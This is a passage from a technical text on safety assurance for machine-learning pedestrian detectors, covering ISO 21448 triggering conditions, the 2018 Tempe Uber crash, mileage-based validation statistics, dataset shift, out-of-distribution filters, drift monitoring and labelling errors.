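Czarnecki and Salay's factors describe causes, while an assurance deficit has to name an assertion in the argument. The following mapping is a synthesis of their definitions and the three types of assertion that Hawkins and colleagues distinguish:

| Factor | Assertion it mainly weakens | What may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Asserted context | The definition of "pedestrian" includes everyone the car must protect |
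| Scenario coverage | Asserted solution: appropriateness | The test images are relevant to the roads where the car will drive |
| Situation | Asserted inference | A low overall miss rate means few misses where a miss is dangerous |
| Sensor | Asserted context | The cameras in the fleet match the one the argument describes |
| Labelling | Asserted solution: trustworthiness | The labels show who was really there |
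| Model | Asserted solution: appropriateness | Results on tested images extend to untested ones |
| Operational domain | Asserted context | The described conditions match those the car meets |

A factor can weaken other assertions too. For example, a vague concept weakens the context, but it also leads to inconsistent labels, which weaken the test results.

Engineers can inspect a sample of cameras for misalignment and check for labelling errors by having people relabel a sample of images. Uncertainty about the concept is harder to assess, because labellers may agree perfectly while following a definition that leaves out wheelchair users. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for developers to identify all significant uncertainties and define them mathematically. That is realistic for an error in distance, but when a definition is in doubt, developers must first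 decide whom the car must protect.

### A distant pedestrian in the rain

Suppose the detector misses a woman crossing the road 80 metres ahead in heavy rain. She is only 21 pixels tall in the image. When the team checks its development data, it finds similar people whom the labellers also overlooked.

Several factors contributed to this miss. Distance and rain made the situation difficult, and a better camera would have recorded more detail. Because labellers had left such shapes unmarked, the network learned to treat them as background. There may also have been too few rainy images, a coverage problem. If the operational design domain excludes heavy rain, the car was also outside it. In Kläs and Vollmer's scheme, the miss involves data quality and model fit, and possibly scope compliance, but the scheme has no class for labelling errors.

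Combinations like this can be dangerous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a case with heavy rain and a partly hidden object, where the perception system became confident too late for safe driving.

The test would not have revealed this weakness, because when a person has no label, it counts a miss as correct and would count a detection as a false alarm. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, or 5%. If it also missed 40 people who have no label, the true miss rate is 90 out of 1,040, or 8.7%, which is above the 7% limit. Hüger's trial excluded objects that the labels marked as unclear, so people who were hard to see may not have been counted there either.

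A miss can have several causes, so a team cannot assign every miss to just one. Suppose that of 100 misses, 60 involve distant people, 50 occur in rain, and 40 involve both. A higher-resolution camera might prevent all 60 distant misses, or only the 20 that occurred in dry weather. The team cannot tell which from the counts alone, so it has to test the new camera in the rain.

The woman's case also creates more than one assurance deficit. The labels make the test results less trustworthy, and the shortage of images of distant people in rain makes those results less relevant. If heavy rain is outside the domain, the team also has to ask why the car was driving in it. Relabelling the images would address only the first deficit.

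## Unclear specifications and triggering conditions

Relabelling images helps only if the team knows what the labels should mean. Engineers mostly use learned components for tasks that nobody can specify in full. A 1,280 by 720 camera image contains 921,600 pixels, and no programmer can state a rule that separates the images showing a pedestrian from all the others, so developers train the network on examples instead. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd call "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon in such an image, because the concept exists at a different level of meaning from the pixels.

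The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. Burton and Herd quote a 2015 definition, which says the gap arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions "are more diverse than the system's explicit and concrete specification". They trace it to a complicated environment, to a complicated system that interacts with people and other machines, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. When driving decisions are transferred to an automated car, for example, its developers have to work out in advance what being careful near a school involves and express it in numbers or examples, whereas a human driver can work it out when asked to be careful.

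### Who counts as a pedestrian

Suppose the detector's specification defines a pedestrian as "a person on foot". This definition excludes wheelchair users, although everyone agrees that the car must not hit them. The specification does not match the clear intention, and adding a clause would fix it for this case.

A person in a dinosaur costume is on foot, so the definition covers them. The network may still miss them because they look unlike anything in the training images, and rewriting the definition would not help with that.

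Someone pushing a bicycle is harder to classify. They are on foot, but the bicycle makes up much of their outline. Whether "pedestrian" or "cyclist" is the better label depends on how the rest of the car's system uses it. If the planning software predicts that cyclists will ride along a lane, the label "cyclist" produces a wrong prediction for a person walking across the road.

The team can keep adding clauses to its definition of "pedestrian" for skateboarders, people lying in the road and police officers on horseback, but it will never know that the list is finished. It can instead replace "pedestrian" with "anything the car must not hit", which covers all these people, but then it has to decide whether plastic bags and pigeons count.

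### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a software bug, and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. A detector that never learned to recognise wheelchair users can work exactly as built and still cause a death. ISO 21448, which ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, published for road vehicles, covers this kind of danger. It calls the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency*, of which there are two types:

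- An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in certain conditions. For example, a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign that its specification omits.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit that does the same, such as a sensor's short range.

A *triggering condition* is the specific circumstance that activates the weakness. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that makes the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition, and the system's poor classification is the performance insufficiency.

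A weak component and a triggering condition together produce a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave hazardously. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. ISO therefore distinguishes misuse that may directly trigger the hazardous behaviour, such as switching on a highway function in a city, from misuse that leaves the driver unable to correct it, such as falling asleep while supervising the system.

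ISO calls a weakness a "potential functional insufficiency" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A weakness recorded under this term resembles an assurance deficit whose possible counter-evidence has been written down but not yet checked.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether people know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are for the pedestrian detector:

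| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the detector finds them | Area 2: tests show that the detector often misses people whose legs are hidden |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has tested people carrying ladders, but the detector would find them | Area 3: nobody has tested people in costumes, and the detector would miss them |

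Testing moves scenarios from the bottom row to the top, and changes to the design or the operating rules move them from area 2 to area 1. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, describes the goal as proving that the function is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Engineers can check the first part scenario by scenario, but the second concerns the size of area 3, whose scenarios nobody can list.

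The word "known" also does not specify who knows. A test driver may see something every day that the software designers have never considered.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The street was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

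| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
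| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system used an object's recent positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, to predict where the object would go. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system instead suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced for fear of violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The designers had not provided for hard braking that would only soften a collision,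 so the system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

In the terms of ISO 21448, the chain runs as follows:

1. **Insufficiency of specification:** the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as NTSB put it, and discarded an object's history at each change of class.
2. **Triggering condition:** a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.
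3. **Wrong output:** the classification kept changing, and the system predicted that she would stand still or move along a lane.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** the car kept driving towards her.
5. **No recovery:** the system held back its brakes, Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and the operator was looking at her phone.
6. **Harm:** the collision killed the woman.

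The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and weak state supervision. The chain above starts from the design because a safety argument has to address it, which is consistent with the board's finding about the operator.

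It is less clear which omission in the design mattered most. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. Adding "cross the road here" as a possible pedestrian goal would have made little difference, because the system classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Keeping her tracking history when her classification changed might have helped more.

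Uber later made both changes, stopped suppressing the brakes and reactivated Volvo's systems. The company then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The simulated system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. This is good evidence that engineers could have prevented this crash. The simulation does not show which change was necessary, because the new software differed in several ways. It also reveals little about how the software would handle unknown scenarios, because it reran only one known scenario.

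### What Uber could have recorded beforehand

Uber knew that its vehicles would encounter people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during automated driving, and their training included motorised dummies on a closed course to teach them to watch for jaywalkers. The scenario therefore belonged in area 2, but the company had relied on the operators to handle it.

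That choice made the argument highly sensitive to whether the operators were paying attention, and here too there was counter-evidence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, although it checked the videos only infrequently. In autumn 2017 it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Two records would have covered most of this:

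| | Crossings away from crosswalks | Attention of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion affected | Asserted context: the classes and goals in the design cover the people whom the car will meet | Asserted inference: the car is safe despite its limits because an operator will step in |
| Missing knowledge | How the car responds to someone crossing mid-block, especially when the classification changes | How often a lone operator looks away, and for how long |
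| Possible counter-evidence | Late braking for a dummy pushing a bicycle on the closed course | Videos of operators using phones |
| Response | Keep the tracking history; add crossing as a goal; test at lower speeds until the results are in | A second operator; an alarm when the operator looks away; Volvo's emergency braking left on |
| What would close it | An acceptable response in a representative range of such crossings | Acceptable reaction times in a representative sample of drives |

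Uber could have assessed both deficits with equipment it already owned. It could have used the dummies to test the car as well as the operators, and its cars already had cameras facing the driver's seat.

These records look easier to write in hindsight than they were. A reviewer in 2017 could have written "people crossing away from crosswalks" from the training material alone. Adding "whose classification keeps changing" would have required examining the tracking software or watching it fail. ISO also did not publish the first version of ISO 21448, a preliminary specification, until 2019.

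### Two claims about the specification

Two of the claims that Burton and Herd rated, using their levels of uncertainty, concern the pedestrian detector's specification:

| | The input space is well defined | The derived requirements are complete |
|---|---|---|
| Type of assertion | Asserted solution | Asserted inference |
| Issue | Nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian | The measurable properties may not reflect the weaknesses that can violate the safety requirements |
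| Severity | Potentially severe, possibly ignorance, at level 4 | Uncertainty at level 3 about whether the properties are complete and valid |
| Remedy | Detect all obstacles, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations in operation | Analyse safety systematically, using measured performance |

The first claim rests on three kinds of evidence: a standardised vocabulary for describing scenes, a list of known triggering conditions, and observations from the road. A vocabulary can only be qualitative, so the developers need the other two to check it. Burton and Herd classify the doubt as one about an asserted solution because it concerns this evidence. The same doubt arises later as a problem of context, when the developers want to add a filter for unfamiliar inputs and must define what counts as familiar.

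Their first remedy, detecting every obstacle, would have helped only partly in Tempe, because the system did detect an obstacle. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A requirement to detect every obstacle therefore needs a second requirement for how the car predicts the movement of objects it cannot classify. Requiring the car to detect everything will probably also make it brake more often for harmless objects.

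The second claim is about the step from a safety requirement to something testers can measure. Suppose the requirement is to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a stated limit on failures. Developers might derive a requirement that the network be robust to sensor noise, and specify how much any single pixel may change without affecting the output. A network can pass that test and still miss people whose legs are hidden. In Tempe, the car hit the woman even though it would have met a requirement to detect objects at least five seconds before a collision.

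Burton and Herd propose finding the causes of failures that tests reveal and adding requirements to address them. An engineer who had seen the classification flicker in one test could have required a stable track. But the analysis starts from measured performance, so it is weakest for failures that no test has triggered.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It proposes a causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies in AI systems, from which it derives safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. It also covers data set management, safety analysis and monitoring in operation, and gives guidance on building an assurance argument. According to ISO's table of contents, the final draft's annex on assurance arguments contains sample assurance claim points for an assumption,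 an inference and a piece of evidence. These match the three types of assertion that Hawkins and colleagues distinguished.

ISO decided that detailed requirements were not possible, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 instead helps each project make its own safety argument. A team that follows it must still decide who counts as a pedestrian and what miss rate is low enough. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the framework to a learned object detector.

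ISO is now revising both documents. A working draft of the successor to ISO 21448:2022, the current edition, entered study on 3 July 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. Two full international standards are to follow it: ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Both entered the work programme on 7 October 2026, and later parts may add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. A separate project on measurement, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began only in June 2026.

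### How many miles would be enough

If nobody can list the unknown triggering conditions, a team might drive until it has met enough of them. Unlike tests built from a list, ordinary driving on the intended roads includes unlisted conditions as often as they occur, but the distance the team would have to drive makes this approach difficult.

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

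(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation is good once *n* exceeds a few dozen. It also gives the earlier limit of six in 100,000 for 50,000 uneventful passes of parked vans.

Now treat each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. Take as the benchmark 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the rate on US roads in the early 2010s. To show at 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a team needs:

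*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. Driving day and night at an average of 30 mph, they would have needed about 26 years to complete the 275 million miles the test requires. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The test is also likely to reject good cars. A car with exactly the benchmark fatality rate has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car that is twice as safe has a 22% chance.

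The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. A team that finds a dangerous weakness will change the software, and must then argue that the miles driven with the old version still count as evidence. Moving the car to another town raises the same problem, since people there may cross mid-block more often.

A low total fatality rate is also weak evidence that the car is safe in a rare condition, because a rare condition adds little to the total even if it is very dangerous. If the car meets a condition once in 100 million miles, it will meet it about three times in the whole test. Three encounters without a death are compatible with a fatality rate of up to 63% per encounter.

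Teams can shorten the test by counting something more frequent than deaths. ISO distinguishes the *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, from the *validation target*, a value used to argue that the car meets that criterion. One of its example targets is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If the limit is one hazardous event per 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without one are enough to show with 95% confidence that the car is within the limit. The team then also needs evidence for an additional asserted inference, from the rate of hazardous events to the rate of deaths.

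### When people disagree about what is acceptable

Some gaps in a specification would remain even if the team knew every failure rate exactly. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Burton and Herd list competing objectives and different stakeholders' ideas of acceptable risk among the causes of an insufficient specification.

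Uber's one-second delay is an example. Braking immediately protects pedestrians when the alarm is real, but endangers passengers and following drivers when it is false. Tests can establish how often alarms are real or false, but not how many needless emergency stops are acceptable to avoid one collision with a pedestrian. A cyclist who uses the road every day may choose a different number than a passenger would.

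The choice of benchmark raises the same problem. Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, including 0.2 pedestrian deaths, and an automated car causes 0.6, including 0.4 pedestrian deaths. Total deaths fall by 45% while pedestrian deaths double. Two people may accept all four figures and still disagree about whether the car is acceptably safe. Another 275 million miles of driving would make the figures more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

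Such a disagreement is not an assurance deficit in Hawkins and colleagues' sense, because no knowledge is missing. A team that records it as one and responds with more testing will spend money on evidence that cannot resolve the disagreement. The safety case should instead present the acceptance criterion as a decision and state who made it, why, and who objected. Related questions can still be factual, such as whether pedestrians in the town would accept the trade-off. A team that has never asked the pedestrians can record that gap as a deficit in an asserted context.

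## When operation differs from the data

A team that has settled its acceptance criterion can still meet it in testing and miss it on the road. Suppose the pedestrian detector may fail in at most 0.1% of encounters, where failing means losing a pedestrian for long enough to delay braking. It fails in 0.05% of encounters by day and 1% at night. Night scenes make up 5% of the test set, so the measured rate is:

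0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0975%

The detector passes. In operation, however, 30% of encounters happen at night:

0.70 × 0.05% + 0.30 × 1% = 0.335%

This failure rate is more than three times the limit, although the detector and its failure rates by day and by night have not changed. A larger test would not have helped. With ten million test encounters, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.096% to 0.099%, entirely below the limit, because it assumes that operation has the same mixture of day and night as the test set.

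### Which part of the distribution changes

*Dataset shift* is any difference between development and operation in the joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input, such as an image, and *y* is the correct answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted its forms by splitting this distribution in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*)

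They use the first split when the input determines the answer, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use the second when the answer determines the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. The definitions follow from the split:

| Type of shift | Assumed direction | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Input determines answer | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y* given *x*) |
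| Prior probability shift | Answer determines input | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x* given *y*) |
| Concept shift | Input determines answer | *P*(*y* given *x*) | *P*(*x*) |
| Concept shift | Answer determines input | *P*(*x* given *y*) | *P*(*y*) |

Pedestrian detection can be modelled with cause and effect running in either direction. A person in the road causes the pattern of pixels, but a human labeller looks at the pixels and picks the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the move from day to night as an example of covariate shift. This is right if the image determines the label, because the images are darker but each still calls for the same label. If the person's presence determines the image, the same change is concept shift, because pedestrians look different but are as common as before. If pedestrians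 are also rarer at night, both their appearance and their frequency change, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues called such cases impossible to solve.

The name of a shift therefore implies that something has stayed the same, and the evidence depends on that being true. Suppose a grey smudge appears in 30% of images with a pedestrian and 3% of images without one. If 10% of all images contain a pedestrian, 53% of images with the smudge do. In a district where only 2% of images contain a pedestrian, that figure falls to 17%. The smudge is still as common as before within each group of images, so this is prior probability shift, and a team that treated it as covariate shift would wrongly keep the 53%. Definitions also vary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition of covariate shift in which *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, so a safety argument should state the formula as well as the name.

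Teams often create the shift themselves when they select data. Discarding images at random does not cause shift. Collecting images mostly by day can produce covariate shift, and keeping extra images because they contain pedestrians can produce prior probability shift. If engineers mainly keep images on which an earlier detector failed, the selection depends on both the image and its label, and any type of shift can result.

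### Reweighting the test results

Under covariate shift, a team can correct its estimate without labelling any new images. It weights each test result by how much more common that input is in operation than in the test set:

estimated failure rate = average of [*P*operation(*x*) ÷ *P*test(*x*)] × *failure*(*x*)

Here *failure*(*x*) is 1 if the detector failed on input *x* and 0 otherwise. In the example, night encounters get a weight of 30 ÷ 5 = 6 and day encounters a weight of 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74. The weighted average is 0.335%. The team only has to know how often the vehicles will meet pedestrians at night, which it could have found out before release.

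Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it gives a few results much more weight. In a test of 100,000 encounters, about 50 failures would occur at night and 48 by day. The ordinary estimate has a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, and the reweighted one about 0.08.

The method also requires that the test set contain every kind of input that occurs in operation. If it has no snow scenes, the team has no snow results to weight, even if it knows exactly how often it snows. A similar problem can occur within a category. Suppose all the night scenes in the test came from lit streets, but the vehicles drive at night on unlit roads, where the detector fails in 3% of encounters. The true overall failure rate is then 0.935%, but weighting by day and night still gives 0.335%.

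Finer weights require a model of how the data were selected. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe training a second classifier to predict the probability that an input entered the data set, and weighting each result by the inverse of that probability. Errors in these predictions distort the weights and therefore the estimate. If the classifier predicts 2% where the true probability is 1%, the result gets half the weight it should. They note that many learning algorithms produce probabilities skewed towards 0 or 1.

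### Estimating class proportions and collecting fresh labels

With prior probability shift, the unknown is how common each class is in operation. Suppose radar passes objects to the camera component, which labels 95% of pedestrians and 2% of other objects as pedestrians. Pedestrians make up 20% of the objects in the test set and 5% on the road. The miss rate stays at 5%, because pedestrians look the same in both settings, but the share of detections that are false rises from 8% to 29%. A planner that uses the 8% figure will give detections too much weight.

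The team can estimate the new proportion from unlabelled data. On the road, the component marks 6.65% of all objects, so:

share of pedestrians = (6.65% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%) = 5%

This works only if *P*(*x* | *y*) is fixed. If pedestrians on the road are further away and the component marks only 80% of them, it marks 5.9% of all objects. The formula then gives a share of 4.2%, a modest error. More seriously, the team still believes the component misses 5% of pedestrians when it actually misses 20%.

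Concept shift requires new labels. Suppose the team decides that people pushing bicycles, whom it had counted as cyclists, are pedestrians. These people make up 4% of pedestrians under the new definition, and the detector misses 80% of them. If it misses 5% of other pedestrians, its overall miss rate for pedestrians becomes 8%, above the 7% limit, though nothing on the road has changed. The team cannot see this in its old test results until someone relabels the images.

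Each type of shift thus leads to a different claim in the safety argument:

| | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The failure rate is acceptable for the inputs met in operation | The error rates are acceptable for the class proportions met in operation | The answers treated as correct in testing are still correct |
| Evidence | Unlabelled road images and reweighted test results | Class proportions estimated from unlabelled road images | Freshly labelled samples from operation |
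| Assumption | Each input still calls for the same answer, and the test set covers all kinds of input | Each class looks as it did in the test set | The sample is recent and representative, and its labels follow the current definition |
| Deficit if unsupported | Unknown failure rate on inputs missing from the test set | Unknown miss rate for pedestrians who look different | Unknown errors on cases outside the sample or since the last labels |

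### Filters for unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting cannot help with inputs that the test set lacks, so developers often add a filter meant to detect them. This filter, called an *out-of-distribution detector*, scores how unlike the training data each input seems and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Some methods, including the Mahalanobis method, compute the score from the network's internal features. Others use signs of uncertainty in the output, such as a low probability for the most likely class. The filter in SMIRK uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar images, and treats a poor reconstruction of a new image as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

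In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd examined what a safety argument assumes when it relies on a filter for unfamiliar inputs to a pedestrian detector. The asserted context is that such inputs will occur in operation and affect the failure rate. Supporting this requires specifying which inputs are familiar, which again raises the uncertainty about how to define the input space.

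The asserted solution is that tests show the filter is effective. A team can show that the filter rejects a chosen set of strange images, but truly unfamiliar inputs are rare and poorly defined, so there is doubt about whether the team chose the right images. Burton and Herd place this doubt at levels 3 and 4 of their scale, where the completeness of the evidence and the structure of the problem are uncertain. They suggest dedicated tests that include synthetic images.

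The asserted inference that rejecting unfamiliar inputs reduces failures needs evidence that unfamiliarity causes failures. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians overall, and 50% in the 1% of encounters where the input is unfamiliar, a perfect filter for unfamiliar inputs would prevent only a tenth of the misses. Burton and Herd recommend experiments to measure how often such inputs occur and how often they lead to errors.

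### How well the filters work

A detector can miss people even in images that resemble its training data, and out-of-distribution filters may not catch these failures. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested filters on a detector that found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 familiar, everyday photographs. They set each filter to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, then measured the share of people it found in the accepted images. With three standard out-of-distribution methods, that share rose only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. These methods did little better than chance at telling safe images from unsafe ones.

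Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a monitor on labelled examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large vision model trained without labels, and it raised the figure to 84.5%. They acknowledge that comparing this result with those of the standard methods is uneven, because those methods were not given labelled failures. The monitor only flags the image and does not find anyone the detector missed, so the car still needs a safe way to respond.

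The new monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six sets of images, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found an average of 29.1% of people without a filter and 34.2% with the monitor. On sketches, it found 34.1% with a standard method and 29.5% with the monitor. Unfamiliarity therefore gives some indication of failure when the change is drastic, and a monitor trained on known failures can miss new ones.

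Combining filters helps less than it first appears. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- A domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain.
- An image monitor compares properties such as brightness and saturation with the training images.
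- A model monitor compares the network's internal features with those from its correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images, and the three monitors together caught 48% of these errors. They also rejected correct results on 31% of the test set. In total they rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

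The model monitor was the most selective, with errors making up 38% of its rejections. For the other two monitors, errors made up 21% to 22%, barely above the network's overall error rate. The image monitor caught every error on images with slight artificial noise, but only because it rejected almost all of those images, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

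### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most of these methods cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane has a feature that the network associates with dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog. Conversely, a familiar photograph that contains several objects may produce an uncertain output because more than one label fits.

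In a test of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, methods based on output uncertainty accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when their thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Larger networks did better, but even the largest network's features could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

The usual remedies have problems too. An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty score shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. Adding an "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. A network trained to identify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

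Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would not establish whether the detector will fail. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as another word for "unsafe". They describe a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings, for which black ceilings are unfamiliar but make no difference to the task. They still recommend detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because a safety case written for one domain gives no assurance outside it. For a pedestrian detector, the relevant evidence is the miss rate among images the filter accepts, measured separately for familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and how often the filter makes the car slow down.

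### Monitoring for drift

*Drift monitoring* looks for gradual or sudden changes across many inputs, whereas filters judge each input separately. It is easiest when the team knows which condition matters. In the day and night example, the detector meets its 0.1% limit only while night encounters make up at most about 5.3% of the total. The vehicles can count night encounters, and the operator can restrict night driving before their share exceeds that value. The count is then evidence that an assumption in the safety argument still holds. Hodge and colleagues point out that a lasting shift may require changes to the safety case and the domain description as well as retraining.

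When no single condition explains the failures, a monitor can measure the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* converts this distance into an estimated error, which serves as a measure of scope compliance. Engineers at the institute corrupted labelled images of traffic signs with effects such as blur and fog, divided them into 1,500 batches of 50, and fitted a curve relating each batch's distance to its error rate. In operation, the monitor can use this curve to estimate the error rate from unlabelled images.

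For ten batches of ordinary traffic signs, the error estimates ranged from 0 to 0.11, and for photographs of house numbers they ranged from 0.88 to 1. A similar estimator for person detection gave 0.01 to 0.15 on everyday photographs and 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from another data set. The distance therefore responds to a change of data set, but Fraunhofer IESE gives no measured error for comparison, so these results do not show that the detector would get 43% to 47% of the street scenes wrong. A curve fitted to blur and fog may not hold for a new town or a new camera, so a safety case that uses it has a deficit in an asserted inference. The team can assess this deficit by labelling some of the new images and comparing the actual error with the estimate.

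No monitor of this kind can detect concept shift when *P*(*x*) stays fixed, even with more images or a better distance measure. The monitor's readings depend only on the inputs and on what the network computes from them. If the inputs follow the same distribution as before, so do the readings, and the monitor raises alarms at the same rate as before the shift.

Suppose children stand behind 2% of parked vans on a route, and the figure rises to 6% after a playground opens out of the camera's view. The risk triples, but the vans look the same, so the distance from the training data, the ensemble's disagreement and the detector's confidence do not change.

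When the answer determines the input, concept shift usually alters the images, and a monitor may detect the change. But it cannot identify the cause from unlabelled images alone, because a change in how pedestrians look and a change in how many there are can have the same effect on *P*(*x*). In principle, two equally common classes could swap appearances without changing *P*(*x*).

The team needs some other way to learn the correct answers. Once the car has passed a van, a rear camera could record who was standing there. Over 200 vans, the count would rise from about 4 children to about 12, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This check is feasible because hidden children are fairly common in this example. To show compliance with a failure limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the team would need about 3,000 freshly labelled encounters with no failures.

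## Wrong labels and cases with no agreed answer

Checking 3,000 newly labelled encounters for failures works only if the labels are right. If 1% of them are wrong, even a perfect detector will seem to fail about 30 times. People produce these labels, often quickly and from the same images the detector receives, even though developers call them *ground truth*.

Some wrong labels are plain mistakes. A labeller overlooks a woman at the edge of the picture, and everyone agrees she should be counted once somebody points her out. Other cases have no agreed answer. One careful labeller calls a boy on a kick scooter a pedestrian, another calls him a rider, and neither has made a mistake.

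A mistaken label makes the test result less trustworthy, which is a weakness in an asserted solution. The claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians still has a definite meaning, and better labels would help show whether it is true. Disagreement about the boy, however, affects what the claim means. As with people pushing bicycles, whether the detector meets the limit can depend on the definition chosen, and more labelling cannot settle which definition is right.

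### Measured error above and below the true rate

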